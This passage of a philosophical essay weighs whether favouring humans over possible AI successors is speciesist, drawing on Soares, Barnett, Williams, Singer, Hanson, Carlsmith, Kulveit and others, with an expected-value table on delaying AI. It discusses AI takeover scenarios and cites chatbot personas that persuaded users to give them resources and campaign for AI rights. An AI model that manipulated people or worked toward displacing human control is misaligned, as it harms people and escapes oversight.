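Keeping this option open may do moral harm. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. If an aligned AI were a moral patient, keeping it in service for centuries while humans decided might wrong it. People could avoid this by not building AIs that are moral patients in the meantime, if they can tell which ones would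 be.

### Soares and the origin of cosmopolitan values

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" partly to stop readers from taking him for a carbon chauvinist. He would count it as a win if weird artificial or alien minds filled the future and had fun in ways he would struggle to understand. But he expects AI to produce a bleak universe in which nobody has any fun.

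In one of Soares's parables, humans who have reached the stars meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but find them too powerful and offer to trade instead. When the humans ask if all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is a human peculiarity. Soares uses the parable to argue that caring about alien minds is itself a human value. The queen is sentient and clever, and humans may wish her well, but that gives her no reason to wish them well. Likewise, an AI would care about sentience or art only if somebody managed to build that in.

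Another parable concerns the comforting thought that an AI's goals would at least be complicated. In it, a superintelligence burns the biosphere and the stars for fuel, then fills galaxies with puppet shows, no two alike. The resulting universe is very complex, but it contains nothing of value because the AI has no feelings and nobody is watching.

If Soares is right, a cosmopolitan has a reason to keep humans in control that doesn't depend on preferring humans as such. Humans are the only beings known to have cosmopolitan values, though many humans don't have them. But Soares says that he is stating his position and won't spend much time arguing for it. The parables show that a being could be intelligent without being kind, but they don't show how often this would be true of AIs that learn from human writing.

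Christiano replied in the comments that an AI might well care slightly about humans. People care a little about what cows and other weak creatures want, and a superintelligence could keep humanity alive and comfortable with a minute share of its resources. Soares objected that human kindness is bound up with other human values. He might use some resources to help fish get what they want, but he would rather use them to turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. An AI's slight care for humans might be bound up with much stranger values, and humans might not like the result.

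*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a later post that tried to revive the debate, calls it unresolved. A contribution to that discussion adds that competition among AIs would tend to erode tiny amounts of caring, unless one AI got far ahead or the AIs could delay acting on their values until they had made secure agreements. The comparison with cows is not very reassuring either, given how people treat farm animals.

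Christiano's reply also bears more on whether humanity will survive than on the accusation of speciesism. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on humans and the rest on puppet shows would spare everyone alive, but the future as a whole would still be nearly worthless by cosmopolitan standards.

### Consciousness, individuality and art

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander sets out what he would want to know about an AI successor. He first asks whether it would be conscious, and he thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared forever. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything smart enough to outcompete humans would have it. But it may belong to only a small subset of useful processes. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing resembling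 them.

He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. As for art and science, even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to get better at making them. But music seems to be a by-product of how the human brain works, and ruthless optimisation for some other goal might remove it.

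An accuser could fairly call some of these demands parochial. An impartial judge would need a reason to rank lives lower because they belonged to a blissful hive mind or to AIs that enjoyed something other than music. The demand for consciousness is much harder to dismiss. Still, some theories count preferences that nobody feels, so an unconscious successor might matter under them.

Consciousness may not be enough for a being to matter morally, however. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes a creature fixed to the sea floor that has no thoughts or emotions, and whose only experience is an occasional faint impression of brightness. He thinks it is fine to say that what happens to this creature matters no more than what happens to an identical one with no experience at all. If he is right, a successionist has to show that AIs would have something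 like pleasures or desires as well as experience.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has made the most detailed case that impartial ethics gives little reason to prefer humans. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compares three moral perspectives. Total utilitarianism with a long view aims to fill the cosmos with happy beings. "Human species preservationism" aims above all to preserve the human species. A near-termist view gives priority to people alive now or soon to be. Aligning AI with human preferences is clearly valuable on the preservationist and near-termist views, but Barnett thinks its value on the utilitarian view is unclear and may be close to zero. He rejects preservationism, partly because he considers it speciesist.

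Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both probably conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. The leading theories also mostly explain consciousness in terms of information processing that machines could also do. Even if an AI's goals look arbitrary, it might take satisfaction in achieving them. Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is much worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip. He also expects AIs that learn from human data to pick up human concepts of value, so their preferences would be much less random than those in the paperclip story.

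Barnett adds that humans are not very good utilitarians. Few want to create happy beings for their own sake, and most would rather preserve wild nature than turn it into data centres full of contented minds. He therefore thinks unaligned AIs could produce more value than humans would.

Two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah, gave the most substantial replies in the discussion below Barnett's analysis. Greenblatt objected that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. He expects nearly all value to come from agents who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. A small minority of such agents might be enough to produce it. If 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use computers to create as much well-being as possible, while the other 90% compete for status, the majority will bid up the price of things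 like land on Earth, and the minority can buy most of the computing power cheaply. Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether it comes from selfish or altruistic motives. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents would create far fewer beings who could be happy.

The important comparison is therefore between thoughtful human altruists and whatever altruists there would be among the AIs. Greenblatt expects that after long reflection the human altruists would agree with him more than the AI ones would, because current training may give AIs messy and specific values. He acknowledged that the considerations in his first reply weren't a clear and strong case.

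Shah used a toy model with a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold 1,000, including utilitarianism. A future that reflects human values equally gives utilitarianism a weight of one in 1,000. If an unaligned AI's values are drawn at random from the million, the expected weight is one in a million, however many sets it draws. The human future is therefore a thousand times better by utilitarian standards. This figure depends on the assumption of a random draw, and the advantage would disappear if training on human data copied human values in their existing proportions. Shah intended the model only to show why someone who holds certain values should dislike redrawing them, other things being equal.

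Barnett asked whether the same worry applied to the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows either. Shah replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI. He also thinks that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why some humans became utilitarians, and that AIs might lack some of these. Barnett expects AIs to feel pleasure and pain, and doubts that utilitarian motives require sharing others' emotions. Part of the dispute therefore depends on whether AIs are conscious, and the rest depends on how training shapes their goals, which researchers can at least study.

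### Is the case for delay speciesist?

In a later post, Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI rests on an implicit speciesist assumption. That case borrows Bostrom's argument that preventing an existential catastrophe matters far more than speeding up progress, because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would only postpone it. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would end all civilisation, but if AIs took over, civilisation would continue under them. Anyone who treats the two outcomes as equally bad must think the AI civilisation would be nearly worthless, a claim Barnett says advocates of delay rarely argue for.

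Several commenters objected that Barnett had shifted the burden of proof. One wrote that the claim that AI civilisation has comparable value to ours is very strong, and that Barnett hadn't supported it. He answered that AIs might do much better than humans or much worse, and that people should suspend judgement.

An invented example illustrates their disagreement. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5%. A human future is worth 100 and an AI future is worth 100 × r, so the two are equally good if r = 1. The expected value is 90 + 10r without the delay and 95 + 5r with it, so the delay adds 5 × (1 − r). If postponing benefits also reduces value by 1 unit, the delay is worthwhile only if r is below 0.8.

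| Value of r | Gain from delay | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the AI future is as bad as the human one is good) | 10 | 9 |
| 0 (the AI future is worthless) | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

People who agree on every other number can disagree about delay because they disagree about r. In Soares's bleak universe, r is about zero. Greenblatt has guessed that AIs which took over might capture 10 to 30% of the value, and that aliens might capture 50 to 90%. Barnett suspects that such estimates reflect a bias towards evolved or biological beings. That may be true of some people, but an estimate of 0.2 isn't speciesist in itself. Someone who gives an AI's pleasure the same weight as a human's could reach that estimate by expecting AIs to feel or create less pleasure.

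Being unsure about r doesn't justify treating it as 1, because the gain from delay depends only on r's expected value. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its expected value is 0.5, and delay is better by 1.5 units. If an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or good, delay is worse only if the good one would be worth more than 1.6 times the human future. Barnett does think AIs might exceed humans, but his argument then depends on some probability that they would do so by a wide margin.

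The loss from delay also depends on the moral theory. On a total view with a very long future, a few years' delay may lose far less than 1 unit. If it loses 0.001, delay is better whenever r is below 0.9998, so almost any shortfall in the AI future would justify it. Delay is also more valuable if people would use the time to find out more about r and could still hand over later. When a commenter made this point, Barnett objected that it gives a special role to human values and ignores people who die while waiting. The second objection appeals to the claims of existing people, to which total utilitarianism gives no special weight.

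### Counting interests and replacing people

Even if r were above 1, that would not settle what anyone may do to people alive now, because their interest in not being killed would still count in full. A happier newcomer makes up for someone's death only if people are replaceable.

Singer discussed whether one being can replace another in *Practical Ethics* (1979), mainly in connection with killing animals. On the "total" view, a farmer who painlessly kills a hen and raises another equally happy one has made nothing worse. On the "prior existence" view, only beings who already exist, or will exist whatever we do, count in the decision, so the new hen can't make up for the old one. Singer was prepared to treat animals with no sense of themselves over time as replaceable, but not self-aware beings, who want things for their own future. In the 1993 edition he compared a self-aware life to a journey.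 Nobody is disappointed if a journey is ruled out before anyone has planned it, but stopping a traveller halfway wastes what the traveller has already put into it.

On that account, Singer would not have allowed anyone to replace living humans with happier machines. He has since moved to hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so he no longer has a direct reason to treat self-aware beings differently. A hedonist who also holds the total view has to accept replacement in principle. They can still object that killing everyone would cause terror, or that nobody knows whether the machines would be happy. Much of the accusation's appeal comes from equal consideration, which many people accept, but at this point the accusation relies on a theory that far fewer people accept.

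Alexander makes the point by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. Sutton has been less sure about a similar case. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes him imagining that AIs take over and "kill us all". He then asks whether it is so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life, which is a question about the species and does not address the people who would die.

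Barnett calls the death of everyone alive a moral disaster, even if equally valuable AIs follow, but he argues that existing people's interests often count against delaying AI. At about 68 million deaths a year, some 680 million people would die during a ten-year pause, around 8% of the world's population. If AI-driven medicine could have saved them, a pause that cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would be expected to cause more deaths among existing people than it prevented. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI would begin preventing nearly all deaths almost at once. With a slower medical revolution, or a pause that reduced the risk by more, the same reasoning could favour waiting.

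A takeover need not be violent, however. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs to work largely within existing institutions even after they become smarter than everyone else, as genetically engineered humans probably would. Forethought, a research group, describes a possible deal in which present-day values govern the region of space around us, while AIs use distant places to create as much value as they can. Living people would keep their homes and could still have descendants, and few of them plan to use other galaxies. The benefit to anyone else would depend on what the AIs did in those distant places, and the deal would protect humans only if the AIs kept to it once they no longer had to.

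## Whether favouring one's own kind is a prejudice

According to step 4 of the accusation, people have no good reason to prefer a human future if AI successors would have lives at least as valuable as human ones. The best-known defence of such a preference is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, published after his death in 2003. Williams was arguing with Singer about animals, but he ends with a case about aliens more advanced than humans, which fits AI better than any of the animal cases.

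### Williams and the human point of view

Williams defends putting humans first on the ground that humans are more important to us. Critics of speciesism often assume that this preference requires believing that humans matter more in the scheme of things. Williams answers that the universe has no point of view from which humans could rank high or low. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help just because they are human, without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

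Singer judges how serious it is to kill a being by properties such as self-awareness, not by species. Williams asks why those properties count as reasons if being human doesn't. We value self-awareness, but we value human beings too. Anyone who replies that the world is simply better if it contains self-aware creatures is relying on a cosmic ranking again.

A critic can escape this dilemma. Teaching notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that people who reject human priority are also judging from a human point of view. They can start from the human conviction that suffering is bad whoever feels it and apply it consistently, without supposing that the universe agrees. The notes also question the burning building example. We would not make the same effort for a person we knew to be in a permanent vegetative state, so the individual's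 properties seem to matter.

Williams has another argument against impartiality. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. Williams thinks anyone who really did this would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that the observer would take in the happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by suggesting that no sane person could bear so much pain, whatever pleasures came with it. That may be so, but a judge can weigh injuries fairly without feeling them. The argument shows that nobody can care equally about everyone, but it doesn't settle whether a policy should count everyone equally.

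### How it differs from racism

Williams thinks racists and people who favour humans justify themselves differently. Few racists thought "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was untrue and helped to keep the racist system in place. But people do treat "it's a human being" as a reason by itself. Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice, since a critic may say that a prejudice is all the deeper when nobody can even try to support it.

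Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually reason, not every way they might. Grau is probably right about Williams, but the reply doesn't help much against the accusation. If an imaginary racist with no false beliefs about anyone's intelligence would still be prejudiced, having no false beliefs doesn't clear someone who prefers humans of prejudice.

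Williams also notes that animals can't ask for a justification or dispute one, so the only question that can arise about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about other races is already prejudiced. This contrast would not hold for an AI that could argue its own case. Williams himself says that if articulate aliens arrived, anyone who thought only about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

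It is also unclear who belongs to our kind. Savulescu calls species an arbitrary biological category. He thinks that if we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon, most of us wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but says we would still call them human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. On that account, loyalty to humanity need not involve substratism, but it becomes harder to explain why an AI that had grown up among people and shared their life could never count as one of us.

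### Whose side to be on

The aliens in Williams's hardest case are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have long run peaceful societies, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture destabilises them. They therefore plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humanity to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea he thinks we already use whenever we help someone because they are human.

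He believes the only question then left is "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's blog post *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). He warns that people who hope to justify humanity's whole hold on the world to some higher authority will end up deceiving or hating themselves.

In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer lists species alongside country, race, ethnic group and religion as objects of tribal instinct. He thinks the courageous answer to Williams is "I'm on the side that does what is right." A racist in a racial conflict could ask Williams's question too, and nobody would think that asking it justified fighting for an unjust side.

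Singer's reply shows that loyalty alone can't settle who is in the right, but not that every loyalty is as bad as racism, since people also feel loyal to their friends and children. His concession to the aliens applies only if a fair-minded and far-sighted judge finds that removing humanity is the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, and he calls it fantastic to suppose that this could happen. A successionist who promises only happier beings hasn't met that condition.

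Williams shows that a person can favour humans without making a mistake about the universe, but he does not show how much weight that loyalty deserves. Grau, who finds the arguments against factory farming entirely convincing, claims only that being human can count morally. He leaves open when it counts and how much.

### Attachment and replacement

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a more detailed account of how attachments give people reasons. On his view, valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means treating the friend's needs as reasons to act that a stranger's needs would not provide, so someone who never saw such reasons would hardly have friends.

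In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second case, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans become infertile and the species dies out without anyone dying early. He thinks that many people would lose heart in either case, and that cancer research, political reform and even scholarship would seem less worthwhile. He concludes that in some respects the existence of people not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) adds that to value something is normally to want it to last. People who value humanity therefore have a reason to want it to continue, apart from any duty to create as much well-being as possible.

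These arguments are about human extinction in general, and Scheffler does not apply them to AI. The infertility case closely resembles the comfortable extinction that Shiller proposed, and if Scheffler is right about it, the last generation would be much worse off than Shiller allows. But AI successors would carry on some of what people value. A physicist might be consoled that machines would finish the physics, whereas a cancer researcher would have no future patients. Wanting humanity to last is also a much better reason for not replacing it than for keeping AIs from living alongside it.

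Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends partiality in the essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist*. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects to AI replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says is hardwired. She also prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people.

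She does not object to change as such, and finds it acceptable that chimpanzee-like ancestors evolved into humans, because each generation came from the last and none was replaced. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas might well be better than the chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees would still have reason to object.

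A racist could also say that his preference is hardwired and compare his race to a family. One commenter told Panickssery that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. So the biological origin of a preference doesn't justify it. But part of her argument doesn't depend on partiality. If someone proposed to sterilise an ethnic group and replace it with happier people, its members could refuse without being racists, because anyone may refuse to be sterilised.

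The comparison with racism is closer, though still imperfect, when someone prefers human descendants to AI ones and nobody would be killed or sterilised. A racist who tries to stop another race from having children wrongs the people who want to be parents, whereas a decision not to build AI successors wrongs no existing AI. It does frustrate the people who want to build them, but their plan might displace everyone else.

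### Explaining the other side away

Each side also has a theory of why its opponents believe what they do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionism, the belief that AI should inherit the world, spreads because it relieves distress. Most people who build advanced AI want to think of themselves as good, but they know the arguments that it could be catastrophic. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and the prospect of extinction is dreadful. Most people have also learned to think of technology as progress, and would rather not be on the wrong side of history. Successionism removes all these tensions because it makes the builder a hero and the outcome good.

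This may explain why some people find the idea attractive, but Kulveit offers no data on whether successionists are more distressed than others or become less distressed after adopting the view. He also says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. One reader objected that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that a similar essay could be written about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he also has notes on what he calls the doom memeplex.

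The economist Robin Hanson offers an evolutionary explanation of the opposite view in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. He thinks our ancestors did well to favour their own factions over rivals, and that our minds have over-generalised this into a rule of favouring "us" more strongly the more different "they" seem. Since AIs seem about as different as anything could, people feel intensely partial against them. He thinks we should distrust this feeling, because he sees creating AI as an expansion into new territory, where the evolutionary pressure behind the feeling should not apply.

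An evolutionary origin alone doesn't discredit partiality, because love of one's children and dislike of pain evolved too. Hanson makes a better argument, which is that the feeling misfires in the case of AIs. But whether it misfires depends on whether humans and AIs will compete for the same things, and Shiller's case for replacement assumes that they will. If they do, AIs would be rivals of roughly the sort that the feeling evolved to deal with, so a successionist can't easily use both Hanson's argument and Shiller's.

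### Hanson's charge of "othering"

Hanson makes his own version of the accusation in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He says that people are now "othering" AIs, as they have long marked out groups as dangerously different in order to exclude or dominate them. He attributes this partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to fear of change. In his view, people other a group when they want to present a united front against it, but the last few centuries have shown that trading with enemies usually works better than trying to control or destroy them.

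Many people worry that AIs without human kindness would seize everything. Hanson replies that incentives already protect us more than kindness does, and he expects them to restrain AIs too. For example, working adults could band together to kill all retired people and take their property, and he thinks law and the fear of becoming the next target do more to prevent this than affection for the old. He also advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it, since a revolt could be terrible and its owners would lose little by freeing it.

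He also asks why people fear AI descendants more than human ones. Each human generation gradually displaces the one before it, and its values drift, mostly for reasons other than rational argument. He says those who worry most about AI demand that it be "brainwashed" to a degree they would never accept for people. After recording more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, he concluded that the best single explanation of the disagreement is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more".

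Hanson's evidence is that people who feel partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt. But someone who first became convinced that AIs would be deceptive would also end up siding with humans, and Hanson admits that the causation can run in both directions. A commenter suggested that people also disagree because many worriers don't expect AIs to have anything that deserves to be called values.

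### Carlsmith's answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's charge in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a series of essays about how to treat minds unlike our own. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. At the start of the series, Carlsmith gives what he considers the shortest argument for AI risk, which is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He says the argument is meant to help intuition and is far from airtight.

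Carlsmith rejects the simplest form of the charge, because Yudkowsky and others who worry most about AI care about digital suffering and don't think it matters what a mind is made of. He also argues that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people, his neighbours aren't bigots for wanting to keep him from power. Companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude from this that AIs will share human values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

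Carlsmith thinks Hanson is right to be uneasy about how much control over the future some people want. *An Even Deeper Atheism* considers Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless future. Human values differ too. If they could reshape everything, people who want as much pleasure as possible would want a very different universe from people who care only about reducing suffering. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody except themselves, and perhaps only themselves at this moment. Yudkowsky doesn't draw that conclusion, and Carlsmith expects that many humans would do far better than the extreme argument suggests. Still, if having different values were enough reason to deny AIs power, it would also be enough to deny power to many humans.

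Carlsmith's alternative, in *Being Nicer Than Clippy*, begins by separating the fear that AIs might kill everyone and steal their property from the fear that they might merely steer the future towards things we consider worthless. People often conflate the two. To isolate the second fear, he imagines humans whose favourite hobby is making paperclips. They obey the law, treat others kindly and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. He then supposes that they are also cleverer and more productive than everyone else. Through honest trade and persuasion they become the most powerful group and eventually turn most of the galaxies into paperclips, while everyone else lives safely on ample property of their own.

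Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it resembles an invasion. People may use force against someone who breaks into their home, but not against someone who lawfully outbids them for empty land. He proposes treating minds with different values as liberal societies try to treat people, by respecting boundaries, cooperating on fair terms and tolerating what others do with their own resources. This tolerance does not cover murder, private torture or owning slaves who suffer. He is unusually willing to extend it to sophisticated AIs that may not be conscious.

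On this view, humans may defend themselves against AIs that attack them, whatever the AIs' moral worth, so resisting a violent takeover is not speciesist. But if people already share the world with peaceful AIs that are moral patients, excluding them from all influence "because they're not humans" would be speciesist, as Carlsmith says. Partiality towards humans isn't a good reply to him, because the AIs could favour one another for the same reason.

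However, liberal norms may not transfer easily to AIs, because they developed among beings who can't copy themselves overnight. If each copy of an AI had a vote, its owner could win an election by buying more computers, without violating anybody's boundaries. Carlsmith admits that the details of sharing power with AIs become difficult very quickly, and he doesn't offer a worked-out plan.

### Consent

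In an appendix to his essay, Kulveit gives an argument that does not depend on anyone's psychology. Most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, and neither would make it right. This argument does not require humans to be better than their successors. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would certainly help, because the patient has authority over her own body. Williams's resisters could say the same to the aliens without mentioning species. Some successionists agree. Shiller rules out force, and Sutton has said that change should be voluntary.

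A strict consequentialist will reply that consent matters only because ignoring it usually makes things worse. If succession would be enormously better, the wishes of eight billion people might matter little in comparison. But the same reasoning would also justify replacing an unwilling group of humans with a sufficiently happy one.

Consent obtained by manipulation wouldn't count either. Kulveit points out that some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without any apparent new insight into moral philosophy. A superintelligence might persuade nearly everyone to step aside, whether or not they should. Kulveit would prefer people to become much wiser, individually and collectively, before they decide.

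It is harder to say whose consent is necessary. If succession needed everyone's agreement, one person could veto it for all, but if a majority were enough, it could end the family lines of people who had voted against it. Letting people hand over only their own share of the future would avoid both problems, provided that those who refused could go on living as they wished. Kulveit goes further and holds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential humans, and that doing so would betray the ancestors who struggled to bring us here. The appeal to potential humans is difficult to combine with the view that unbuilt AIs have no claim to exist, since the same reasoning would apply to merely possible people.

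Carlsmith's paperclip enthusiasts raise a different problem, because they take over without forcing or deceiving anyone. Customers agree to their own purchases, but nobody votes on the combined effect. Hanson would say that power has always passed between generations this way, and that parents don't consent to their children outvoting them. But a society can decide in advance whether to create minds that will own property and hold office, a choice it doesn't have with its children. Declining to create them takes no rights away from anyone who already has them. Once such minds exist and have a good claim to those rights, refusing becomes much harder to defend, so a company that builds the minds before asking the public has already made part of the decision.
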